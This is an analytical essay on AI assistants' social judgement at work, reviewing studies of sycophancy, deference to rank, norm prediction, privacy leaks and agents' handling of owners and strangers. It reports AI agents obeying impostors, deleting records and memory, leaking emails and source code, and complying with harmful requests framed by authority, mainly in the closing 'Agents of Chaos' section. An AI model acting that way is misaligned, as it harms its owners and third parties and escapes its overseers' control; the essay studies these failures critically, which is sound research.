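Training can work against these rules. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Such flattery is a social failure as well as a factual one. Someone who shows a colleague a bad plan usually wants approval but needs to hear about the problem, and a socially skilled colleague can tell them without humiliating them.

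Models can also give worse answers to people with less standing. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT put a short biography of the user before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a non-native speaker with little formal education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The correct answers were the same for everyone, so differing needs can't justify the gap in accuracy. These models are now old, and education isn't the same as rank at work.

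Models can also give different advice to different people. Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models advised women to ask for lower starting salaries than men with the same qualifications. Even if this advice reflects a realistic forecast of what employers will pay, a woman who follows it makes lower pay more likely.

### Principals, bishops and head chefs

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested workplace rank more directly. They had models hold conversations of up to 15 turns while playing 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous chef. Human checkers agreed that one character outranked the other in 96.5% of pairs. The researchers looked for four effects known from human psychology: leaders say "we" more and "I" less,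 subordinates adapt their language to superiors, superiors are more persuasive, and subordinates comply with superiors' harmful requests.

Four of the six models showed a statistically significant pronoun effect. When GPT-5 played the superior, "we" and similar words made up 3.7% of its words, compared with 3.2% when it played the subordinate. The effect may depend on the set-up, because *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (2025) cast models as leaders and non-leaders and found that most did not reproduce the human pattern. Rank did not significantly affect how much Vijjini and colleagues' characters adapted their language.

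The other two effects matter more for safety. In the persuasion test, one character tried to change the other's mind, using opening arguments from an existing collection of dialogues. In the compliance test, one character made a request that models are supposed to refuse. Some requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. The table shows how often the other character was persuaded or complied.

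| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by superior | Complied with subordinate | Complied with superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

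Superiors did better in every row. That consistency is more convincing than any single gap, though the models all played the same kinds of roles. GPT-5's differences are small. If the conversations were independent, a 2.5-point gap would need about 1,700 conversations per condition to reach the usual threshold for significance, and the 2.2-point gap in compliance would need more than 900. Most of the compliance was partial. After five turns, GPT-5 had fully complied with 2.0% of requests from superiors and 1.4% of those from subordinates.

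GPT-5 also judged whether a character had given way, and human annotators agreed with it in about four cases out of five. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference. But the conversations may have revealed who was the boss and biased GPT-5 towards judging that the subordinate had yielded, which could exaggerate the difference.

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models resist rank better, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4.1 has the largest compliance gap in the table. The low persuasion gap for Llama 3.1 70B is also doubtful. It is based on superiors persuading the model in 18.5% of cases, but the paper's appendix reports 20.9–22.5%, depending on the point in the conversation. With those figures, the gap would be more than 5 points, close to that of the much smaller Llama.

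A gap in persuasion between ranks isn't always a bias. The researchers matched topics to the characters' fields, so a sous chef who gives extra weight to the head chef's opinion about food may be reasoning well. The extra weight is harder to defend when the superior has no special knowledge of the subject.

The researchers then told GPT-5 to show no authority bias. Superiors persuaded it in 1.8% of cases and subordinates in 1.6%. The gap almost vanished, but only because nobody persuaded it often, and an unbiased model should still accept a good argument from anyone. The same kind of instruction worked better against harmful requests, where refusing is the right answer. Compliance fell to 0.3% for superiors and 0.2% for subordinates.

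Vijjini and colleagues doubt that training on human preferences causes the effects of rank, though it may teach models to flatter. They compared versions of two open models trained on example answers with versions also trained on preferences, and found no significant difference in the persuasion or compliance gaps. They suggest that these effects come mainly from the original training on human text and from the conversation itself. A proper test would also need a version trained only to predict text, since training on example answers could itself teach deference.

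### Playing a subordinate and being an assistant

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, quotes Vijjini as saying, "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss." The chatbot could simply be playing the role it was given. A model asked to play a priest talking to a bishop may write a deferential priest because that is realistic, as a novelist might. It doesn't follow that the model would defer to a director who writes to it as an ordinary user.

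In the same article, Manjunath points out that companies do deploy assistants in roles such as nurse, paralegal or junior analyst, and that each role brings social pressures. This is a fair point, because a system prompt that assigns a junior role isn't very different from one that assigns a character. Developers who want an assistant to stand up to its users should therefore be careful about giving it a junior role.

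The design also makes it hard to tell whose rank matters. When the principal makes the request, the model answers as a teacher, and when the teacher makes it, the model answers as a principal. The second conversation may produce more refusals because the model respects teachers less, or because it portrays principals as stricter. Changing only who asks, and keeping the assistant's role the same, would separate these explanations. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that, for requests that models sometimes refuse, attributing the request to an authority significantly raised compliance in three newer reasoning models, from 25% to 35%.

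### Senior and junior models

Firms increasingly have agents work with other agents, and may give them ranks too. Sociologists have studied how such labels affect people. Joseph Berger and colleagues' expectation states theory holds that members of a group working on a task quickly form expectations about how useful each person's contributions will be. They base these expectations partly on status characteristics, such as gender, race or occupation, even when these are irrelevant to the task. The group gives more chances to speak to those it expects more from, and judges their suggestions more favourably. They then have more influence, which seems to confirm the original expectation.

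In a 1972 experiment, Berger and colleagues paired Air Force enlisted men who couldn't see each other, and led each to believe that his partner had a different rank. The men had to judge whether patterns contained more black or more white, which was almost impossible to tell. Each made a choice, learned his partner's choice and then decided again. Those who believed their partner ranked higher gave up their own choice more often, although a higher military rank doesn't mean better eyesight.

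Emilio Barkett adapted this experiment in his thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two models separately rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. They then learned about each other, saw both ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials. The stronger model is GPT-4.1-nano, and the weaker one is GPT-3.5 Turbo.

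| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the stronger model | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of the stronger model | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Stronger and weaker model | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
| Stronger and weaker model | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Stronger and weaker model | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |

Between identical models, the senior deferred much less than it did under equal labels, and the junior deferred much more. But the prompts also indicated whose judgment should take precedence, so a junior that deferred was partly following instructions. In a pilot study that described only the models' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points, which was not significant. The labels also concerned expertise in judging sentiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether models defer to irrelevant status, as the enlisted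 men did.

Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh rank labels, because the weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its rank. However, the stronger model deferred just as often when the labels were equal, which is hard to explain if the models were responding to ability. In another condition, the models were told only their partner's rating, which is very little evidence of who is more capable, and both still deferred in about 75% of trials.

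The way Barkett counted deference may explain the pattern better. A model could defer only if its rating differed from its partner's, and two copies of the same model probably agree more often than two different models do. Counting only the trials in which the models disagreed would show whether ability has any effect of its own.

When a stronger model was paired with a weaker one, the senior label mattered mainly because it reduced the stronger model's deference, which fell from 76% to 37%, while the weaker model's hardly changed. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found something similar in 12-turn discussions between copies of GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. Models in authoritative roles gained influence by holding to their positions while the others remained flexible, and had no influence if they stayed neutral. Models cast as experts or admired figures had more influence than those whose power came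 from a formal position.

A firm that names one agent the senior reviewer may therefore find that it is less likely to accept corrections from the others. That is harmful only when the senior agent is wrong, and Barkett measured how often models changed their ratings but not whether they were right to do so. The film reviews he used are already labelled positive or negative, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the senior agent's resistance to correction made the final ratings less accurate.

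## Can models tell which norms apply in a situation?

Leading language models are very good at predicting what Americans on average will call appropriate. They are much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies, and they predict harsher reactions to a breach than people do. A model may also disclose private information even when it can state the norm against doing so.

### What makes a rule a norm

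In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) explains norms by what people expect of each other. She holds that a rule is a group's norm if enough people prefer to follow it, provided that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's behaviour matches their beliefs about what they ought to do only if they also expect others to conform.

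An analyst may follow a rule against forwarding drafts of salary figures because her colleagues follow it and would think badly of her if she didn't. If she learned that everybody forwards such drafts and nobody minds, she would probably forward them too. The rule works as a norm for her because her preference for following it depends on what she expects others to do and think. Locking her screen when she leaves her desk may be only a habit, which she would keep up even if nobody else did it or cared.

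Legislatures and courts make laws, officials enforce them, and they stay in force even where most people ignore them. Norms depend on ordinary people's approval and disapproval, and they can conflict with the law. In the United States, for example, most private-sector employees have a legal right to discuss their pay with colleagues, but people in many offices still avoid the subject.

Bicchieri's account also explains why norms are hard to observe. People may stop following a norm they support because they think everyone else has stopped, or keep following one that few of them support. If everyone in a firm would be happy to publish salaries but assumes the others would object, nobody will suggest it. An assistant could therefore get the norm wrong if it looked only at what people do, or asked only for their own opinions.

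### Predicting an average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings. The researchers asked four models to estimate each scenario's average rating, and compared the models' errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

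GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average and came closer than all 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points and came closer than at least 98% of the people.

However, the models estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose five people rate laughing in a job interview as 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which averages 6. A model that answers 6.5 is closer to the average than four of the five people, but all five might have guessed 6 if asked what people in general think.

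Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared standard rather than a personal taste. This is partly right, but people differ in how much swearing or kissing they tolerate. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, made a fairer comparison by having 320 people estimate the norms too. The six models tested still clearly did better than the average person. The advantage is therefore real, though the claim that a model beat every participant is largely due to the design of the first study.

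Predicting an average is also easier than judging a single case. Raters' individual quirks largely cancel out over 40 ratings, and a scenario of three or four words leaves out most of what makes real situations difficult. For example, whether someone should laugh during an interview depends on who made the joke and whether they meant it as a joke.

Some of the models' largest errors seem to come from missing context of this kind. People rated reading in church about 6.5, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.4. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, and the models' answers fit someone reading alone during the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people rated it 4.0, perhaps because "mumble" usually has a bad sense, even though mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

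Strimling and colleagues think such errors may mark a limit on what a system can learn from text, since the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from .29 to .60. But GPT-5 rated reading in church at about 8, so a model trained mostly on text can avoid at least that mistake. The correlations also mean that checking one model's answers against another's will catch fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

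On Bicchieri's account, these ratings also cover only part of a norm. They measure what people approve of, but not what people expect others to do or whether they would act differently if those expectations changed.

### Ninety societies

An assistant in an international firm also has to know where norms differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating for each scenario in each society.

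All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43–49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only .23 to .33, and at no more than .40 after correcting for noise in the data.

I think the low correlations matter more than the narrow spread. A forecaster who knows little about a society should guess close to the world average. Squared error is smallest when the ratio of the guesses' spread to the true spread equals the correlation, which here would be roughly 23–33%. The models' estimates already vary more than that. Prompting them to exaggerate cultural differences would therefore tend to increase their errors, unless they also learned which societies differ and in which direction.

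The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but at .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for behaviours that people object to as vulgar. They suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly, giving models more to learn from. That seems plausible, since guidebooks warn travellers about kissing in public and rarely mention newspapers, but it remains a guess because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

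Prompting in the local language helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, each model's ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to its own estimates for the United States. An assistant that hasn't been told where it is being used may therefore apply something like its idea of American norms.

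The survey may misrepresent some societies because it used convenience samples, in which students made up 70% of respondents on average. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy, so a mismatch between students and everyone else is unlikely to explain the low correlations.

None of this tests the norms of groups smaller than a society. Two firms on the same street can have opposite rules about discussing pay, so an assistant can't infer a firm's rule from its country.

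### Who will object, and how?

If the analyst breaks a norm, her colleagues may say something, complain behind her back or let it go. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced the term metanorm in 1986 for norms about enforcing other norms, and here it means shared expectations about who will enforce a rule and how. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that culture determines which roles may sanction which others, for what and in which contexts.

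In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know these expectations. They took 450 breaches of norms, such as someone wearing his brother's underwear, from a collection of everyday situations and wrote a male and a female version of each. They asked 871 American raters what the person who broke the norm would feel, what observers would feel, and what observers would do and should do. The observers were family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, or strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

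The raters expected people to intervene less the less well they knew the person:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models predicted much more intervention than the raters did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while the raters still preferred restraint. The models also mostly left out shame and guilt. Among close friends and family, these made up about 19% of the emotions that raters expected, compared with 4–11% for the models. A model that predicts only anger from a mother embarrassed by what her son did would miss that she may apologise on his behalf or help put it right.

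Rai and colleagues also report that models got worse at predicting whether observers would impose a sanction as social distance increased. The average F1 score for what observers would do fell from about .8 for close ties to .48 for strangers. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and its maximum is 1. But another paragraph of the paper gives .69 for close ties, and F1 tends to fall anyway when the predicted outcome is rarer, as sanctions from strangers are. The difference between the reactions that people and models predicted is better evidence of a harsh bias.

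Rai and colleagues measured that bias against what people expect observers to do, rather than what observers actually do. They note that people often overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If the raters did too, the models are even further from how observers actually behave. They suggest that the bias arises because online text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance and because later training rewards decisive answers, but they tested neither explanation and used only one wording of the prompt.

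An assistant that expects too harsh a reaction to a breach can give bad advice. Suppose the analyst accidentally sends the salary draft to one colleague and asks how much trouble she is in. If the model expects anger and a formal complaint, it may recommend an apology to the whole department, which would tell everyone that the draft exists. Speaking privately to the colleague and the finance lead would probably be enough. If the assistant notices somebody else's breach, it also has to consider whether objecting is its job.

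### What information may go where

Many workplace norms concern information. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to its context. Salary figures may be confidential, for example, but nobody objects when they go to the payroll provider every month. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes the theory, passing on sensitive text violates privacy only if it breaches the context's norms.

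The theory describes each flow of information by five parts. Changing any one of them can change whether the flow is appropriate:

| Part | In the salary request | A change that could make sharing acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The analyst's assistant | The finance lead sends the file |
| Recipient | The regional director | The finance lead asks for the file back |
| Subject | The employees whose pay is listed | The director asks only about their own pay |
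| Type of information | Draft salaries by job title | The total for the whole firm |
| Terms of transfer | The analyst may use the draft but not pass it on | The finance lead has agreed that directors may see it |

An assistant can use the five parts to work out what to check, but it still has to know what this firm considers appropriate for each combination. Existing norms can also be bad. For example, secrecy about pay can hide the fact that a firm pays women less than men for the same work. A test that takes its right answers from current rules won't show whether a model can recognise a bad norm.

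*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) reduces the decision to share information to two questions: whether the context calls for it, and whether the recipient has a legitimate role there. Both answers must be yes. The difficult case is a recipient whose role would entitle them to the information in a different context. A director, for example, may be allowed to see salaries when approving the budget, but not when asking for them in a curt message late in the day. Checking the director's title wouldn't help, because the title is genuine.

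In the study's conversations, one model tries to get private information out of another. The study scores the second model on sharing information when it should, as well as on withholding it, because a model scored only on withholding could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

In early tests, models often revealed private information. In *ConfAIde*, a 2024 benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, GPT-4 did so in 39% of the contexts where people wouldn't, and ChatGPT in 57%. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which reviews this and later work, reports that small variations can change models' judgments about when it is appropriate to share information.

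*PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, found that models could answer questions about privacy norms well but still leaked information when they carried out tasks as agents. GPT-4 did so in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. GPT-4 is now old, but research on the gap between judgment and behaviour continues. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) studies it in realistic agent workflows.

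Newer models can do well on a single task and still disclose too much about a user over many tasks. *CIMemories*, a benchmark for assistants that remember facts about their users, gave models a series of tasks that each called for some of the stored facts and not others. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of facts that GPT-5 had disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. An assistant that handles hundreds of emails a month would have many more than 40 opportunities to disclose something inappropriately. Telling models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

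*Capable but Careless* tests agents that operate ordinary applications on a screen and have to share some information while withholding the rest. It describes a common failure in which the agent shares more than the task needs. For example, a director who asks for the total salary cost might receive the whole spreadsheet. This can happen without anyone deceiving the agent, which may correctly recognise that the director is entitled to an answer but not check whether everything in the attachment is part of it.

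### Cues that people see and hear

People also learn which norms apply by watching others. Someone who walks into a meeting and finds two colleagues sitting in silence will probably lower their voice before anyone explains why. An assistant that receives only text cannot see or hear how the people in the room are behaving.

Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested how well AI models capture what people see in social scenes. They used 250 three-second clips of people doing things alone or together. At least ten people had rated each clip on features such as how close together the people were, whether they were communicating and how pleasant the scene was.

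The researchers used probes rather than questions, as other teams have done to look for beliefs inside language models. They fitted the probes to the activity of more than 350 models on 200 of the clips, then tested how well the probes predicted people's ratings of the other 50. Many of the image models predicted the layout of a scene well, but image and video models predicted social ratings poorly. For every rating of the action or the social interaction, the best model was a language model given captions written by people.

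The experiment is too narrow to support the claim by Leyla Isik, the senior researcher, in Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* that AI systems need to recognise what people are doing and "can't right now". Of the models tested, 348 handled still images and only 8 handled video. For the image models, the researchers averaged the activity from seven frames, which removes the order of events, so someone offering a hand could look the same as someone pulling it away. Marketplace's *AI can't read the room* (2025) notes that the models were open-source and didn't include all the latest ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about today's leading assistants, many of which accept images or video.

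The language models succeed because the people who wrote the captions had already watched the clips and worked out what was going on. A caption such as "two friends laugh over a phone" contains most of the social judgment, and the language model only has to use it. Garcia (2025), in *A Large Scale Study Social Scene Judgments*, likewise found that language models come close to human judgments of social scenes. Describing the scene in words also made a model in *NormAct* much more likely to respect the norm.

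Longer interactions are harder. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 403 videos of people talking to Jibo, a small tabletop robot that can turn its head and body but has no arms. In some videos Jibo was a companion for exchanging personal stories, and in others it was a wellbeing coach in students' rooms or people's homes. Three trained annotators marked where the robot behaved well or made a social error, and explained why. In one video, described in the 2025 version of the paper, the robot repeatedly fails to respond until the participant takes over leading the conversation by saying "let's talk about wellness".

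Eighteen models then did eight tasks based on these annotations. The table gives accuracy on five of them. The last three offered five options each.

| Task | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a social error? (yes or no) | 55% | 77% |
| Is this an error, good behaviour or neither? | 32% | 57% |
| What did the robot say or do next? | 69% | 87% |
| Why was this an error? | 55% | 63% |
| What should the robot have done? | 48% | 54% |

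Most models did no better than chance on the yes-or-no question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model tested, scored 40%. However, the human figures come from annotators who may have known the dataset's definitions of an error well. When the researchers showed GPT-4o some examples first, its accuracy rose from 39% to 55% on why something was an error and from 39% to 48% on what the robot should have done. The examples probably taught it something about the annotators' standards. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from unfamiliarity with local norms, which a new employee would also have to learn.

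SHREC is the more relevant of the two studies for a text assistant, because it also tested some models on the transcript alone. GPT-4o explained errors correctly 36% of the time from the transcript and 39% with images as well, and it correctly judged whether there was an error 50% of the time in both cases. Poor vision therefore can't be the only reason for its low scores. Judging a conversation from the words is most of what an email assistant does, and GPT-4o had trouble with that too. The images may have added little because image-based models received only 15 still frames per segment, which can easily miss a brief glance or a hesitation. The transcript would usually miss these as well.

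Better video processing wouldn't solve the problem for an assistant that only handles email, because it doesn't receive the video. If the finance lead replies "fine" to a request for the draft, colleagues who were in the room may know she was upset, but the assistant sees only that one word. It can still ask her whether she is happy for the draft to go out, as a person reading the same email often should. The video results are more directly relevant to assistants that join calls or speak aloud, but developers would need to repeat the tests with current models.

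## Can AI agents find their way in an organisation?

To handle the salary draft well, an assistant has to know who in this firm may see it, whom to ask, and whose objection would matter most. It usually starts with only a short description of its user. In tests, agents have often served whoever was talking to them, though they did better when a request was plainly harmful and the right answer was to refuse. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents can work out who has influence without a formal title.

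### What the organisation chart leaves out

An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but not whom people go to when they are stuck or who tends to take whose side. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, point out that even a correct list of the powerful people may not be enough to predict who will support or resist a decision. It also helps to know whether those people act together, which groups they represent and whom each of them influences.

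Suppose the analyst wants to change how the firm calculates bonuses, and three department heads have to agree. If two of them always follow the finance lead on pay, the analyst should talk to her first. An assistant that instead drafts a separate email to each department head gives poor help, even though it has read the organisation chart correctly.

David Krackhardt tested whether this kind of knowledge is associated with power in *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990). He studied a firm of 36 people that sold, installed and maintained information systems. The 33 who completed his questionnaire reported whom they and each of their colleagues would go to for help or advice. Each respondent therefore described the whole firm's advice network, which had 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible links.

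To check the maps, Krackhardt counted an advice link as real only if both people confirmed it. If Ann said she went to Bob for advice, Bob also had to say that Ann came to him. Krackhardt then measured how closely each person's map matched the confirmed links, and did the same for friendships. The employees also rated one another's power.

Colleagues gave higher power ratings to people who saw the advice network accurately. This held even after Krackhardt accounted for their formal rank and how central they were in the networks. Accuracy about friendships had no such relation to power. He concluded that knowing how the informal network runs can itself be a source of power.

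Krackhardt studied one small firm and couldn't show whether knowing the network brought people power or the reverse. A person with a reputation for power may hear more about who consults whom. But later research gives some reason to doubt that power makes people more observant. Labianca (2013) cites a 1998 study by Tiziana Casciaro, in which people in higher formal positions saw the advice and friendship networks less accurately, and a 2011 experiment by Brent Simpson and colleagues, in which powerful people made more errors in learning who influenced whom. These studies measured position, whereas Krackhardt measured reputation, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone might gain influence by watching colleagues closely, then stop watching once they have a title and everyone comes to them. If so, an AI assistant trying to learn how a firm works may learn more from an analyst than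 from a director.

Friendships can still affect what happens in an organisation, even if understanding them accurately didn't give anyone a reputation for power. When a union tried to organise staff at the same firm, it relied on an enthusiastic supporter who had few friends there, failed to win over the employee at the centre of the friendship network, and lost the vote. Krackhardt attributed the defeat partly to this mistake.

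### Who gets attention, and who should

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or is affected by it, which for the salary draft includes all forty people in the firm. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers prioritise stakeholders by three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the higher the priority, or salience, they give it. Power can rest on force, money or prestige. A claim is legitimate if people regard it as proper, and urgent if it can't wait and matters a great deal to whoever makes it.

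The three attributes combine into seven types. The labels below are from the theory, and the examples apply them to the salary case.

| Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Dormant | The director, on a day when the draft doesn't interest them |
| No | Yes | No | Discretionary | Employees whose pay is in the draft and who don't know that anyone has asked for it |
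| No | No | Yes | Demanding | A recruiter who emails that they need the figures by five |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dominant | The finance lead, who owns the file |
| Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous | The director, curtly demanding the file |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dependent | An employee whose pay will be wrong unless someone corrects the draft tonight |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive | The finance lead, asking for the draft back at once |

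The label "dangerous" points to the right problem, because the director is in a hurry to get the file and has the means to do so, but has no authority over it. It is a strong word for an impatient director, though, since Mitchell and his colleagues were thinking of wildcat strikes and sabotage.

The theory describes what managers do, which isn't always what they ought to do. Interviews with the organisers of two large sporting events supported its main prediction, that stakeholders with more attributes get more attention. In the salary case, the director, who has two attributes, would get more attention than the employees listed in the draft, who have one, even though a leak would hurt the employees most. An assistant that learned from ordinary office behaviour could easily pick up the same priorities.

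Some later researchers have argued that urgency shouldn't count in deciding who is a stakeholder, and that the main question is whether the claim is morally legitimate. It seems best for an assistant to use different attributes for different decisions. Power and urgency are reasons to answer the director quickly and tactfully, but not to send the file.

Legitimacy is also broader than authority. The listed employees have a legitimate interest in the draft but no right to tell the assistant what to do with it. A stakeholder model therefore has to record whose interests count and, separately, whose instructions count.

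### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in February 2026 in which a team based mainly at Northeastern University set up six agents and let many people write to them. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, files and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

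The team wrote up eleven case studies, most of them about failures. Several of the failures resulted from a mistake about who someone was or what they were entitled to.

| What the agent got wrong | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ash put a stranger's secret above its owner's need for email | It disabled the owner's email program, while the secret stayed on the mail server |
| Several agents treated strangers as entitled to their help | They ran commands for them, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and the text of nine |
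| Ash treated a person with a complaint as someone who could give it orders | It deleted records, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped helping other people |
| Ash mistook a stranger for its owner | It deleted its memory and settings and let the stranger reassign control |
| Ash accepted a stranger's document as the rules of the server | It removed people from the server, including researchers |
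| Ash again mistook a stranger for its owner, in a test after the two weeks | It emailed its contacts an accusation against a named person |
| Flux took its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | It posted its own source code in public |

The complaint is the most instructive of these cases because it was justified. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them objected. He had a legitimate and urgent claim to have his name removed. When he rejected Ash's offer to remove it, Ash made larger and larger concessions until it promised to leave the server altogether. The researcher had no authority to decide whom else Ash should serve. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that it could stay, and it agreed immediately.

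*Agents of Chaos* attributes such failures to the lack of a stakeholder model. The agents could not reliably tell owners, strangers and affected third parties apart, or rank their obligations to each. They tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness and sensitivity to distress made Ash easy to exploit.

The diagnosis is plausible, but these cases can't show how much insistence matters. The researchers were trying to break the agents and usually kept pushing after a refusal, so most of their successes would follow some pushing whether or not it was the cause. A better test would have both the owner and a stranger make the same request, once calmly and once insistently. Ash may have obeyed its owner quickly because it ranked its owner above the others, or only because the owner had spoken most recently.

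Some of the failures also stem more from misidentifying people than from poor social understanding. An agent that obeys an impostor may understand that it should serve its owner but mistake the impostor for that owner. Human employees fall for impostors too, but they can often check by calling back on a known number or walking down the corridor. The agents mostly had text to go on, and a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as one stream of text. The researchers regard this as a structural weakness, since a line declaring who the owner is doesn't give the model a way to verify the owner's identity.

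The agents' errands for strangers are stronger evidence for the diagnosis, because the strangers didn't have to deceive them about anyone's identity. The agents could tell that the person wasn't their owner and that the request didn't benefit the owner, but they still complied unless it looked harmful. In an office, a visitor could have the analyst's assistant spend the afternoon on the visitor's work.

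### How often do agents fail like this?

We can't tell from case studies how often these failures happen. The researchers wanted to show that they can happen, which takes only one example, and didn't estimate their frequency. They also didn't record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

The set-up was also riskier than it needed to be. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software for personal assistants. Its developers advise against letting several people use one agent or letting untrusted people message it directly. The team did both, and placed almost no limits on what the agents could do on their machines. A firm that followed the advice would presumably see fewer of these failures. But the advice is hard to follow fully in an office, because an assistant with an email address receives messages from strangers.

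Agents also handled some situations well:

- One agent refused, in more than 14 variations, to pass harmful instructions to other agents or to accept made-up signs of authority.
- Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender, even when the person described it as a harmless exercise.
- Jarvis, which had already revealed private emails, refused to alter them.
- Doug and Mira rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.

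Doug and Mira reached the right answer for a poor reason. They confirmed their owner's identity by asking the account that the warning described as stolen. They then took each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on the same check. If the warning had been true, they would have kept obeying the impostor.

In most of the other successes, the request was harmful whoever made it, so the agent could recognise that it shouldn't forge emails, for example, without knowing who its owner was. The agents had more trouble when a request would have been fine from one person and wrong from another, as with the salary draft. That pattern fits the diagnosis, but there are too few cases to establish it.

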